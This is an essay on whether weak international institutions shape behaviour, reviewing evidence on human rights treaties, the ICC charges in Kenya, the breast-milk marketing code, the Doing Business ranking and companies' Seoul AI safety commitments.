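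Hathaway suggested that governments receive credit for signing and, with so little monitoring, feel less pressure to do anything more. Richard Nielsen and Beth Simmons looked for such rewards in aid, trade agreements and praise, and found little sign of them (*Rewards for Ratification?*, 2015). Their finding leaves the bad ratings unexplained, unless the ratings result from how countries choose treaties or how observers score those countries.

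In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied about 150 countries from 1976 to 1999. They scored each government's use of political killing, torture and imprisonment on a five-point scale and counted how many of the main human rights treaties it had ratified. Governments that had ratified more treaties tended to be more repressive, but countries whose citizens belonged to more international NGOs had better records. They concluded that the wider human rights movement helps even where the treaties are empty promises.

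Their result concerns NGOs and treaties separately, so it doesn't prove that domestic groups make treaties work, although it is sometimes taken that way. NGOs might do just as well with no treaty to cite. Eric Neumayer (2005) tested the two together in *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?* He found that ratification was associated with better practices in countries that were more democratic or had stronger links to international NGOs. In autocracies with little civil society, it was associated with no improvement or with deterioration.

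Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) examined one treaty at a time and sorted countries into stable democracies, countries that had never been democratic, and those in between. Ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with less torture in the in-between group but made no clear difference in the other two. The pattern was similar for fair trials under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Simmons also found benefits from the women's convention, including a more equal balance of girls and boys in school.

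To deal with selection, Simmons looked for factors that make a government more or less likely to ratify but don't directly affect torture, such as a country's legal tradition and how hard its constitution makes ratification. If countries that ratify because of these factors also torture less, the treaty is more likely to be the cause. The method fails if a factor affects torture by another route, as legal tradition might through the way courts treat confessions.

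### Who joins

The sharpest exchange on selection concerns money. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept a legal duty, under Article VIII of its founding agreement, not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Simmons had found in 2000 that governments which accepted this duty were less likely to impose restrictions afterwards. Jana von Stein (2005) re-examined the finding in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*

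Von Stein modelled which governments accepted the duty and then how those governments behaved, allowing for unmeasured qualities, such as a determination to open the economy, that could affect both. This removed most of the treaty's apparent effect. The Fund's staff generally encouraged governments to accept the duty only after those governments had removed their restrictions and looked able to manage without them, so acceptance was mainly a sign that a government was already reliable.

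Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) by pairing governments that had accepted the duty with very similar ones that had not, and they still found an effect. Pairing accounts only for measured differences. Von Stein's method also addresses unmeasured ones, but it relies on assumptions about how they work that nobody can check directly. Both studies also have the same problem with dates as the sulphur studies. If a government lifts its restrictions to qualify for a treaty, the treaty has changed its behaviour before it signs, and a study that begins with the signature will miss that change.

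Selection can make a treaty against torture look harmful. James Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, found that dictatorships with several political parties were more likely to join the Convention against Torture than dictatorships with one party or none, and also tortured more. People can use parties to press the government to sign, but the regime also tortures people who oppose it through them. In a state where fear keeps everyone silent, there may be less pressure to sign and less torture. Simply comparing dictatorships that joined with those that didn't would then make the convention seem responsible for torture that party politics had brought about.

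In a later study, *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (2010), Daniel Hill matched countries that had ratified a treaty with similar ones that had not. Ratifying the women's convention was associated with better practices, but ratifying the torture convention or the civil and political covenant was associated with worse ones. Yonatan Lupu, in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), used each country's whole history of joining treaties to estimate how willing it was to commit itself. He then compared equally willing countries that had and had not ratified. He still found a positive effect for the women's convention, but found no detectable effect for the other two.

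The women's convention has the best support in these comparisons. This may be because discriminatory laws and girls' school attendance are easier to observe than torture, which would fit Dai's emphasis on information. Governments may also find it easier to send girls to school than to restrain their own police.

### A moving yardstick

Another problem with the torture results is that observers have become better at finding torture. Suppose a government tortures 100 people a year in 1985 and monitors learn of 30. By 2005 it tortures 60, but monitors learn of 48 because there are more NGOs, better access and a broader idea of what counts as torture. Torture has fallen by 40 percent, but the number of known cases has risen by 60 percent. If the government ratified the convention in between, a researcher who relies on the reports will conclude that torture increased after ratification.

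Christopher Fariss's *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) uses a statistical model to correct for changes in the standard behind annual human rights scores. The model combines 13 sources covering 1949 to 2010. Some are scores based on annual reports, and others are records of mass killings and executions that researchers compile and revise in later years. The model lets the standard for the annual scores vary from year to year but holds the standard for the later records fixed, so those records serve as a baseline. On the corrected measure, governments' treatment of their citizens has improved since about 1980, and ratifying the torture convention is associated with a better record, whereas on the uncorrected measure it is associated with a worse one.

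In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov questioned the anchor in Fariss's model. If governments are committing fewer massacres but torturing as much as ever, the model would treat a change in the kind of abuse as a change in observers' standards. The improvement largely vanished when they changed the assumptions about which standards can move, though Fariss has since defended his choice. The early findings that treaties make torture worse now look unreliable, but the corrected measure doesn't establish that treaties reduce it, because the governments that join may be those that would have tortured less anyway.

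Cosette Creamer and Simmons avoided part of the selection problem by studying what happens after ratification. Parties to the torture convention must report regularly to a committee of experts, which questions them in public. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019) found that taking part in this process was associated with less torture. It also found that NGOs sent the committee their own reports, domestic newspapers covered the sessions and legislators took up the criticism. Creamer and Simmons's follow-up, *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), documents similar activity under other treaties.

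This evidence fits the theory of domestic enforcement most closely, because it includes the people who are supposed to carry the institution's influence. But governments partly decide when to report, and many are years late. A government that is bringing its police under control may also be more likely to report on time. If so, comparing prompt and late reporters would overstate the effect of the review.

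### A small average and a strong effect

An average effect near zero can hide a substantial effect in some countries. Suppose 100 countries ratify a treaty, and it cuts abuse by 5 points on a 100-point scale in the 30 where domestic groups have both a reason and an opportunity to act, but does nothing in the other 70. The average effect is 1.5 points. If the standard error is 1, this result is not statistically significant, and researchers will report that they found no effect. Analysing the 30 countries alone would raise the standard error to about 1.8 because the sample is smaller, but an effect of 5 points would still be clearly significant. If ratification also made a few governments more repressive, the average would be even closer to zero.

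But anyone can say this about any disappointing average. Researchers can group countries in many ways, and one who tries ten independent groupings on a treaty that does nothing has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one "significant" effect.

The human rights studies give some reason for suspicion, because they find the effect under different conditions. Neumayer finds that treaties help more in more democratic countries. Simmons finds the benefit in partly democratic countries and little in stable democracies. Courtenay Conrad and Emily Ritter, in *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture* (2013), found that the torture convention improved practices under leaders who were secure in office and had no effect under insecure ones, who may respond to newly confident protesters with more force. This fits poorly with the theory that governments comply because they fear losing office.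 The three findings may be compatible, since a leader can be secure in a partly democratic country. But if a supporter of domestic enforcement can claim all three as confirmation, it is hard to see what result would count against the theory.

In a fair test, researchers would identify the countries with strong domestic groups before seeing the results, using measures that predate the treaty, such as press freedom and the number of active NGOs. Otherwise a treaty that failed everywhere but coincided with a growth in NGOs could look like a success. Researchers would also have to test whether the treaty's effect differs between countries with strong domestic groups and those without. A statistically significant effect in only one set of countries isn't enough, because that can happen when the two effects are nearly the same size.

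The best opportunity to test this may be the review process, since committees often have a queue of countries waiting. Suppose a committee drew lots to decide which countries to review first, much as Anderson and colleagues chose Chinese cities at random. Suppose also that two years later, countries with strong domestic groups had improved by 6 points if reviewed and 2 if still waiting, while countries with weak groups had improved by 3 if reviewed and 2 if waiting. The review would then add 4 points where groups are strong and 1 where they are weak, as the theory predicts. If it added 4 points in both, reviews would work, but probably through officials and not through campaigners or voters. If countries with strong groups improved by 6 points whether or not they had been reviewed, the groups would be producing the improvement without the institution.

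## Whether international criticism strengthens supporters or opponents

In 2006 Dai extended her argument about domestic groups to elections. Elections make a government more responsive to whichever side has more leverage and information, so they help compliance only if the supporters of compliance have that advantage.

The sewage example shows that elections can make a government less likely to build the treatment plant. Before the secretariat published its readings, building it would have lost the government a net 7.5 percent of the decisive votes. Suppose whoever decides values the plant as highly as winning 2 percent of those votes. A ruler who rigs elections and feels only a tenth of any swing will build it, because 2 − 0.75 is positive, while an elected minister who feels the whole swing won't, because 2 − 7.5 is negative. Once people can read the figures, building the plant gains 4.5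 percent of those votes, so the elected minister has more reason to build it than the ruler does.

### Elections and trade rules

Rickard's comparison of majoritarian and proportional systems tests the part of this argument about leverage. Breaches of trade rules are hard to observe, so Rickard counted the complaints other countries filed over them. Complainants win about 90 percent of cases, so a complaint is a fair sign of a breach.

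Among well-established democracies, majoritarian electoral rules raised the annual chance of a breach by nearly 7 percentage points compared with proportional rules, and the expected number of breaches was four times as high. The difference in annual chance shrank to nearly 4 points when Rickard included a wider range of democracies. The difference did not depend on the United States, a frequent defendant.

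Electoral systems rarely change, so Rickard's study mostly compares different countries, which may differ in other lasting ways. It also didn't measure what voters knew, so it can't test the part of Dai's argument about information.

World Trade Organization rulings can also be backed by trade retaliation, which weak institutions cannot use. After the organization ruled against the American steel tariffs in 2003, the European Union, China and Japan announced that they would retaliate. The European list included citrus fruit from Florida, another closely fought state, and President Bush dropped the tariffs that December. The threat had given voters outside the steel states a reason to want compliance, whereas a weak institution has to rely mostly on existing supporters.

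### The charges against Kenyatta and Ruto

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It can send a convicted person to prison, so it has more formal power than most of the institutions discussed here. But it is weak against anyone who controls a government, because it has no police and depends on governments to arrest suspects and hand over evidence.

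Kenya joined the court in 2005, but this didn't prevent the violence that followed its disputed election of December 2007. A commission of inquiry cited in the Nuremberg Academy's *Assessing the Acceptance of International Criminal Justice in Kenya* counted about 1,300 dead, and hundreds of thousands of people fled their homes. People interviewed for OpenGlobalRights' *Lessons from Kenya* said Kenyan leaders had paid little attention to the threat of prosecution.

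Kenya's parliament then failed to set up a special tribunal, and the ICC's prosecutor took up the matter. In January 2012 the court's judges confirmed charges against Uhuru Kenyatta, a leading Kikuyu politician, and William Ruto, a leader of the Kalenjin. The prosecutor had accused them of organising violence on opposite sides. The two men formed the Jubilee Alliance and ran together, with Kenyatta as the candidate for president.

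Kenyatta and Ruto presented the court as a tool of the West, but most Kenyans seem to have supported it. ReliefWeb's *Why Kenyans Voted For ICC-Indicted Candidates* cites a Gallup poll from October 2012 in which 70 percent supported the court, while 22 percent intended to vote for Kenyatta and 15 percent for Ruto, or 37 percent in total. Only 7 percent of those polled need to have both supported the court and intended to vote for one of the two men (70 + 37 − 100). Most of the men's voters could have been among the 30 percent who didn't say they supported the court.

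Chatham House (2013) reported polls from January 2013 in which Raila Odinga led Kenyatta by 46 percent to 43. Kenyatta won on 4 March with just over half of the vote, avoiding a second round by fewer than 10,000 votes. The Nation's *Did the International Criminal Court Help Elect Kenya's Next President?* reported that the ICC's prosecution of Kenyatta had energized his Kikuyu base.

According to a summary of his working paper on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin compared Kenyatta's estimated support in each region with the level expected from polls taken before the charges. The charges seemed to have considerably reduced Kenyatta's support where it had been moderate, but little had changed where it had been very strong or very weak. Chaudoin's *Replication data* (2018) cover 2010 to 2012, so they can show how support changed before the election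 but not how people voted.

So the charges probably lost Kenyatta votes among swing voters. He may still have gained overall, because the charges also gave him an ally. If he lost 8 points in regions with 30 percent of the voters, he lost 2.4 points nationally, and an ally who brought in a tenth of the electorate would have more than made up for that.

It is less clear how much the court contributed to the alliance. Duck of Minerva considers it exceedingly unlikely that the two men would have worked together without the charges. But they had been on the same side in the 2002 election, and Ruto had since fallen out with Odinga and needed a new partner. Many of their own people were also unconvinced by the campaign against the court. In a survey described in OpenGlobalRights' *Why an anti-ICC narrative may help Kenyan leaders win votes*, only 53 percent of Kikuyu and Kalenjin respondents agreed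 that the court was biased. Many of the rest may have voted for the alliance for the usual ethnic reasons rather than out of anger at the court.

Once in office, the accused could use the state to fight the case. Helfer and Anne Showalter describe how the government campaigned through Kenyan, African and global institutions at once, condemning the court while cooperating enough to deflect accusations of impunity. The prosecutor withdrew the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014, complaining that the government had not handed over evidence. The judges ended Ruto's trial in 2016, after extensive interference with witnesses. Hirschmann (2026) recalls in *Organizational sense-making in international institutions* that African resistance peaked that year with a threat of mass withdrawal. Only Burundi left in that wave. Bower (2019) adds in *Contesting the International Criminal Court* that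 the court's rules gave its opponents legal arguments for narrowing those rules, but also helped its supporters respond.

The intervention failed to convict the people responsible for the violence. The record on preventing a repetition is better, because there was no mass violence in 2013. Fear of further charges may have helped, but so might the new constitution of 2010, or the fact that the leaders of the two communities that had fought were now on the same ticket.

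*International Criminal Accountability and the Domestic Politics of Resistance* (Hillebrecht 2020) found that five of the 32 people the ICC had indicted later ran for high office, and all five won. This is weaker evidence that indictment helps candidates than it seems, because suspects who expect to lose have little reason to run, and only Kenyatta and Ruto ran in a country classed as a consolidated or emerging democracy.

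Hillebrecht compares Kenya with Lebanon, where a UN-backed tribunal investigated the 2005 assassination of Prime Minister Rafik Hariri and accused members of Hezbollah, which belonged to one of the two main political blocs. The charges gave Hezbollah's existing allies a reason to stay together. In Kenya, people on both sides were charged, which gave former enemies a reason to unite. Charging both sides may therefore create broader opposition than charging only one.

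### When both sides mobilise

Chaudoin concludes more generally that criticism that encourages a rule's supporters will also alarm its opponents, so the result depends on how the two sides compare. Some opposition is likely, since there would be little need for an institution if nobody at home benefited from breaking the rule. According to Duck of Minerva, his model implies that criticism has most effect when the two sides are about equally strong, because strong supporters would have won anyway and weak ones will lose even if they try harder.

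A standard formula for contests shows why. Suppose the chance that the town builds its treatment plant equals the supporters' share of all lobbying effort. If both sides face the same costs and spend only what is worthwhile, this share equals the supporters' stake divided by the sum of both sides' stakes. Now suppose the secretariat publicly names the town, which raises what supporters feel they have at stake by half.

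| Supporters' stake | Opponents' stake | Chance of compliance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 13% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 91% | 94% |

In the first row, the supporters roughly double their effort. Their chance would rise to 17 percent if the water company didn't respond, but the company increases its own effort by more than a third, which halves the gain.

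In this example, opponents can shrink the gain from criticism but can't turn it into a loss, because the criticism doesn't raise their stake. Criticism can cause a backlash only if it raises the opponents' stake too. If it doubled the stake of the opponents in the second row, the chance of compliance would fall from 50 to 43 percent (15 ÷ 35), even though the supporters' stake also rose. The charges in Kenya similarly raised the stake of the accused, who stood to lose their freedom.

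A reader of the Duck of Minerva post objected that Chaudoin's account should start earlier, before a country joins an institution. At that point, the reader argued, firms that benefit from tariffs are usually well organised, and exporters who would benefit from open markets are not. Membership gives exporters a reason to organise, while the firms can do little more than they already do. The blogger replied that few groups try their hardest to defend something nobody is attacking. They disagree about how much more effort opponents could make, which researchers could measure, for instance by comparing lobbying budgets before and after a ruling.

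### Criticism from friends and from rivals

While Chaudoin focuses on groups with interests to protect, Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, focuses more on who does the criticising. In a Public Seminar summary of her book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), she argues that criticism from an ally is more credible and effective, but that allies are reluctant to criticise one another. Rivals criticise constantly and often provoke defiance. So governments use public shaming most where it is least likely to work. For example, much of the criticism of American AI policy comes from China, and vice versa.

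As with the human rights treaties, an average can hide such differences. For example, eight of ten criticisms might come from rivals and each set a cause back by 1 point, while two come from allies and each advance it by 3 points. The average effect would then be −0.2 points, even though the allies' criticism helps.

Leaders may also provoke criticism deliberately. In *State shaming often ineffective*, an interview published by Stanford's CISAC, Terman suggests that Western condemnation of Russia's law against "gay propaganda" probably made Vladimir Putin more popular at home. If a government passes a law because it expects foreigners to object, they might do more good by staying silent.

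An experiment in Israel found a backlash even against an ally's criticism. The US State Department grades countries on their efforts against human trafficking, and Tier 3 is the worst grade. Researchers showed 1,135 Israelis American grades for their country. A demotion to Tier 2 made little difference to support for stronger efforts against trafficking, but a demotion to Tier 3 lowered support by 9 percentage points.

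The United States is Israel's closest ally, so this result doesn't fit a simple division between friends and rivals. But when the State Department actually put Israel in Tier 3 in 2001, Israeli officials were alarmed and did much more to fight trafficking. A Tier 3 ranking can put American aid at risk, so they had reason to worry. Resentment among voters doesn't necessarily change policy if officials have their own reasons to act and few people vote on the issue.

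Survey experiments usually show the criticism to everyone in a group, but outside a survey people choose what they read. When a researcher gave Chinese internet users the choice, the less nationalist ones were more likely to pick a story about hostile American criticism of their government's early response to Covid-19, and it had little effect on them. Experiments that force exposure could therefore exaggerate how a whole population would react. On climate policy, New Security Beat reports that strong nationalists are less willing to express regret after foreign criticism, and that some reject the criticism or want their country to carry on in defiance.

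An international body can also make an unpopular policy easier to accept. Spaniards became less opposed to spending cuts when they learned that an international institution required them, according to *The Effect of International Actors on Public Support for Government Spending Decisions* (2025). The effect was stronger for the European Union than for the International Monetary Fund. Both can withhold money, though, so people may have concluded that their government had no choice. A government couldn't use that excuse if the body could only make recommendations.

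### Going after the people who report

A government that dislikes criticism can try to silence the people who supply the facts. In 2009 Ethiopia banned human rights work by NGOs that received more than 10 percent of their money from abroad. In 2012 Russia began requiring foreign-funded NGOs that engaged in political activity to register as "foreign agents". Such laws do the most damage to the groups that international institutions rely on, because those groups often can't raise enough money at home.

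Suparna Chaudhry, in *The Assault on Civil Society* (2022), argues that governments use violence against NGOs when they face an immediate threat, such as a protest. They prefer registration rules, funding limits and other legal or administrative restrictions when the threat is slower, such as a group that might influence an election, partly because these restrictions attract less condemnation. Kristin Bakke, Neil Mitchell and Hannah Smidt, in *When States Crack Down on Human Rights Defenders* (2020), argue that governments use restrictions to avoid monitoring. A government that has promised to respect human rights but keeps violating them has more to fear from people who can prove it.

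It is hard to tell how often international criticism causes these restrictions. Abusive governments attract more criticism and also have more to hide, so criticism and restrictions would occur together even if criticism had no effect. Elections and domestic protests may matter more than criticism. A rise in restrictions soon after a critical report, in countries where abuse and protest had not changed, would be stronger evidence that criticism causes them.

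*Silencing Their Critics* (2021), by the same three scholars and Suthan Perera, examined whether the restrictions reduce criticism from international NGOs. After governments imposed one or two kinds of restriction, this criticism increased, since local groups protested and found other ways to get information out. When governments combined many kinds, it declined. A few years after a thorough crackdown, a country may therefore appear to have fewer problems because local groups can no longer report them.

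Supporters of compliance fared better in Kenya. In late 2013 Kenyatta's government backed a proposal to limit foreign money to 15 percent of an NGO's budget. The NGOs campaigned against it, and parliament rejected it that December. The campaign could succeed because Kenya still had a legislature willing to defy the president and a press that covered the debate.

### Without elections or free NGOs

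Even when a dictatorship has suppressed its critics, other people may still have some leverage. Officials can act on professional advice. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, the NGO that rated Chinese cities had some success because a higher level of government cared about the results. Investors also have influence because rulers need money.

Chen (2017), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Production Integration, and Property Rights Commitment in Non-democratic Regimes*, argues that international organisations increase this influence. They publish information about a government's actions and give foreign companies and lenders a place to coordinate, so a ruler who seizes one firm's property can expect trouble from many others. Local firms also benefit if foreign and domestic businesses are so intertwined that the state can't easily treat them differently. Some private Chinese companies,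 for example, brought in foreign owners to get the better protection given to foreigners.

Chen tested this on 105 non-democratic countries from 1975 to 2005. Chen measured how secure property was by the share of a country's money that people kept in banks rather than as cash, because people deposit money only if they expect to get it back. Chen also counted each country's memberships in highly institutionalised political and economic organisations, and measured foreign involvement by what the economy paid to foreign workers, lenders and owners.

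On average, more memberships made no difference. An effect appeared only where foreign involvement was high and the ruler faced few domestic constraints, which Chen scored from 1 (hardly any) to 7. The estimated first-year effect of one more membership, in percentage points of money kept in banks, was

0.263 − 0.253 × constraints + 0.072 × foreign involvement

This comes to 0.8 points when the constraint score is 1 and foreign involvement is 11, which is about average. It is close to zero when the constraint score is 4.

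These numbers imply a long-run effect on people's trust in banks that is hard to believe. In Chen's model only about 31 percent of an adjustment happens in the first year, so 0.8 points per membership eventually become 2.6. Six more memberships, roughly the difference between a typical country and one with many, would then add about 16 points, while the measure's standard deviation across all these countries and years is only 10. Part of the estimated effect may come from something else, such as a ruler's broader decision to open the economy, even though Chen tried to allow for this.

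To separate cause from coincidence, Chen used the number of years since a country's independence. Older states have had more time to join organisations, and Chen sees no direct reason why their property should be safer. But these regressions compare each country with its own past, and within one country that number rises by one every year. The estimated effect of memberships would therefore include the effects of anything else that grew steadily over those decades, such as the spread of bank branches. This may be why the method produces a clear average effect when the main analysis found none.

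Even if Chen is right, the result provides little evidence about weak institutions. The organisations counted include the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which can withhold money. Memberships in organisations without important political or economic functions did not have the same effect. Chen also didn't observe any investor pressing a government. Investors want their own property protected, which gives them no particular reason to ask for fair trials or safer products.

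Rulers can also use an international institution against their opponents. Hillebrecht and Scott Straus call this the "international legal lasso." A leader refers a case to a tribunal, hands over a rival, and gets credit for cooperating. The institution may be effective in such a country and still weaken the government's critics.

### Telling support from backlash in advance

Researchers can check several things before an institution criticises a government, and should, because almost any outcome looks predictable afterwards.

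| What to check | Helps supporters | Helps opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and money on each side | About even | Opponents far ahead |
| What the criticism threatens | A policy | The freedom or office of popular politicians |
| Who criticises | An ally or a respected body | A rival |
| How voters see the issue | As a practical problem | As a matter of national pride |
| Position of NGOs | Free to publish and raise money | Under several kinds of restriction at once |

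The signs can conflict. Israelis reacted badly to criticism even from an ally, perhaps because the worst grade offended their pride. When a rival criticises a country where the two sides are evenly matched, Chaudoin would expect the criticism to have its largest effect, while Terman would expect it to do harm.

An institution could test this with findings it already planned to publish. It could measure the strength of supporters and opponents in 60 regions, then randomly assign whether people in each region first hear a finding from a neutral body, an ally or a rival. If compliance rose by about 6 points in evenly matched regions regardless of the source, and barely changed elsewhere, the balance between supporters and opponents would matter more than the source. If compliance rose by 6 points after criticism from an ally and fell by 4 after the same criticism from a rival, the source would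 matter more.

The researchers would have to record the government's actions and those of each side, such as the money it raised and the officials it met. Opinion polls alone would have missed the Israeli officials' response in 2001. The researchers would also need to follow events for several years, because Terman thinks defiance can gradually become part of a country's identity. A study that ended after one angry year could not distinguish a government that later gave way from one that never did.

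## Whether NGOs and published reports can hold companies to international pledges

Voters can't directly punish a company that breaks an international pledge, so NGOs and journalists who want it to keep the pledge usually have to work through its customers, investors, legislators or rivals. The company needs customers and investors, legislators can make it harder for the company to do business, and rivals look for any advantage over it. Each group needs something different before it will act.

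### How publicity reaches a company

Customers can put pressure on a company only if they hear about the breach, care about it and can switch to another company. The water company in the bathing-water example can ignore its customers because households can't change sewerage companies. Where customers can leave, a boycott may succeed even if the company loses few sales. Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) found that American companies were more likely to give in to boycotts that drew a lot of media attention. Businesses that build products on an AI model can often switch to another one, but they probably choose mainly on ability and price, which a missing safety report doesn't affect.

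Investors mostly act when a breach threatens their returns, and they need reliable information to judge whether it does. Such information is scarce for companies whose shares don't trade publicly. Anthropic filed for a public share sale in autumn 2026. In *AI #192*, the blogger thezvi noted that the filing lets outsiders compare what the company tells investors with what it says elsewhere.

Legislators can summon executives or threaten a law, but only if the company has a presence in their country and the subject is worth their time. Rival companies know best what it costs to behave well, and they can advertise their own good conduct. But they can also make a pledge harder to keep, since a company that is alone in keeping it may lose business to those that don't.

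A hypothetical example shows which promises publicity can protect. Suppose a new AI model will earn its developer $100 million a month. Writing a proper safety report costs $1 million, and delaying the release by a month to fix a problem costs $100 million. If the developer breaks either promise, the press notices and 3 percent of its customers leave for a year, which costs it $36 million (0.03 × 12 × $100 million). The developer will therefore publish the report but won't delay the release. To change that, more than 8.3 percent of customers would have to leave (100 ÷ 1,200), and more still if a rival could launch a similar model during the delay. Downs and colleagues made the same point about states: embarrassment can be enough to make a state keep a promise when it would gain little by breaking it, but the penalty has to grow with the gain.

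### The breast-milk code

NGOs have been using an international rule against baby milk makers for more than forty years. In the 1970s doctors and charities blamed these companies for infant deaths in poor countries, where many mothers had to mix formula with dirty water or dilute it to make it last. The companies advertised to the public, gave new mothers free samples, and sent saleswomen dressed as nurses into maternity wards. If a mother relied on the samples, her own milk could dry up by the time they ran out.

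In 1974 War on Want, a British charity, published a pamphlet called *The Baby Killer*. A Swiss group translated it under a title that accused Nestlé of killing babies, and Nestlé sued for libel. Nestlé won in 1976, but the judge imposed only small fines and urged the company to rethink its marketing. The trial also gave the accusation far more publicity than the pamphlet had.

American campaigners first tried to put pressure on companies through their shareholders. An order of Catholic nuns that held shares in Bristol-Myers, an American infant formula maker, sued it for misinforming shareholders about its sales methods, and the settlement put the nuns' evidence before the other shareholders. This tactic was of little use against Nestlé, a Swiss company, so in July 1977 campaigners asked Americans to stop buying its products, most of which were not for babies. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings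 the next year, and the dispute then moved to the World Health Organization (WHO).

In May 1981 the WHO's member states adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with the United States against. Under the code, companies should not advertise formula to the public, give samples to mothers or promote their products in clinics. The code is a recommendation, and the WHO can't penalise anyone who ignores it. But it provides for fire-alarm monitoring, because NGOs are meant to tell companies and governments about breaches. The International Baby Food Action Network, which campaigners founded in 1979, has collected and published reports of breaches ever since.

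Nestlé agreed in 1984 to follow the code, and the campaigners called off the boycott. A weak institution's rule had helped change what one of the world's largest food companies promised to do, although the boycott had begun nearly four years before the code appeared. The code probably helped by turning a quarrel about Nestlé's morals into a list of practices the company could stop, which gave both sides a way to end the dispute. In 1988 campaigners resumed the boycott in several countries, complaining that hospitals were still getting free formula.

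By 2022, according to a joint report by the WHO, UNICEF and the network, 144 of the WHO's 194 member states had put at least part of the code into law, but only 32 had laws that closely matched it. It is harder to tell whether companies now break the code less often, because the network's reports list breaches, and more volunteers will find more breaches even if marketing improves.

Anna Taylor avoided this problem in *Violations of the International Code of Marketing of Breast Milk Substitutes* (1998) by having researchers interview random samples of mothers in four cities. In Bangkok, 97 of 370 mothers had received free samples of formula, bottles or teats, compared with 1 of 385 in Dhaka. Bangladesh had a law on such marketing, while Thailand relied on a voluntary code. This suggests that the law mattered, although Dhaka was also a much poorer market, where companies had less to gain.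 But in 2003, Victor Aguayo and colleagues found that breaches were about as common in Burkina Faso, which had regulations, as in Togo, which had none.

Four decades after the vote, companies were still marketing formula widely. In a WHO and UNICEF survey of 8,500 parents and pregnant women in eight countries, published in 2022, about half said formula companies had targeted them with marketing. Much of it now reaches them through their phones, and volunteers are less likely to see it there than on a poster in a clinic.

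Investors joined in late. FTSE4Good, a stock index for companies that meet social and environmental standards, excluded formula makers until it wrote new criteria for them. It admitted Nestlé in 2011. Campaigners objected that the criteria were weaker than the code. A company can thus gain a reputation for compliance by meeting an easier standard than the one it promised.

Campaigners on AI have a harder task. Anyone can recognise a free tin of formula and a nurse can photograph it, but the public can't see whether a developer tested a model properly or ignored the results.

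### What the Doing Business ranking changed

Rankings are easy to report because readers only have to understand who came above whom. For about fifteen years the World Bank published one of the best-known, the Doing Business index, which compared how easy governments made it to run a company and eventually covered 190 economies. The Bank can withhold loans, but a low rank carried no penalty of its own.

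Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that governments chose reforms to raise their position in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, even though a low rank carried no formal penalty. In their survey experiment, the ranking also affected how professional investors judged a country's prospects. They describe how Indian ministries worked together for years to improve the country's position. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

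It is much less clear that business became easier. The index relied on experts who estimated how long a procedure, such as getting a construction permit, should take under the law. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), by Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, compared these estimates with what companies told the Bank's surveyors. The legal times were a poor guide to the companies' experience, because where administration was weak, dealings with officials mattered more than the written rule. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by rewriting a regulation that few officials followed.

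Some governments also benefited from changes to the data. The Bank suspended the index in 2020, and its review found irregularities affecting China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the Bank's board, reported in September 2021 that senior figures had pressed staff to improve China's result in the 2018 edition. Staff changed the data, and China moved from 85th to 78th. At the time, the Bank was asking its members for more capital and needed China's support. WilmerHale traced some of the pressure to Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, who denied wrongdoing. The Bank abolished the index in the same month as the report.

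The staff came under pressure because people believed the ranking mattered. A successful ranking of AI developers would attract similar pressure, and the ranking organisation would find it hard to resist if it needed a developer's money or permission to test models.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government noted that they included companies from the United States, China and the Middle East. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France.

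The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company couldn't keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it promised "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy the model at all. Signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models.

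These promises are more demanding than most voluntary pledges, but they have gaps. Companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and they can withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do disproportionate harm. The promises don't require a company to publish its test results by the day it releases a model. A company can also change its approach, provided it publishes its reasons.

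There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep international pledges. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test models before release, and Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access.

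The summit in France began on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded all sixteen companies and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, uses the Midas Project's tracker, so it doesn't independently confirm the grades. It lists six companies as fully meeting the commitments, four as partly meeting them and six as falling short.

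METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, is a better check because METR only records which companies have published a framework. A version from around the deadline lists ten of the original sixteen companies. The other six were Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, IBM and Samsung, although IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. On the Midas Project's reading, only six of the ten companies that published a framework did everything they had promised.

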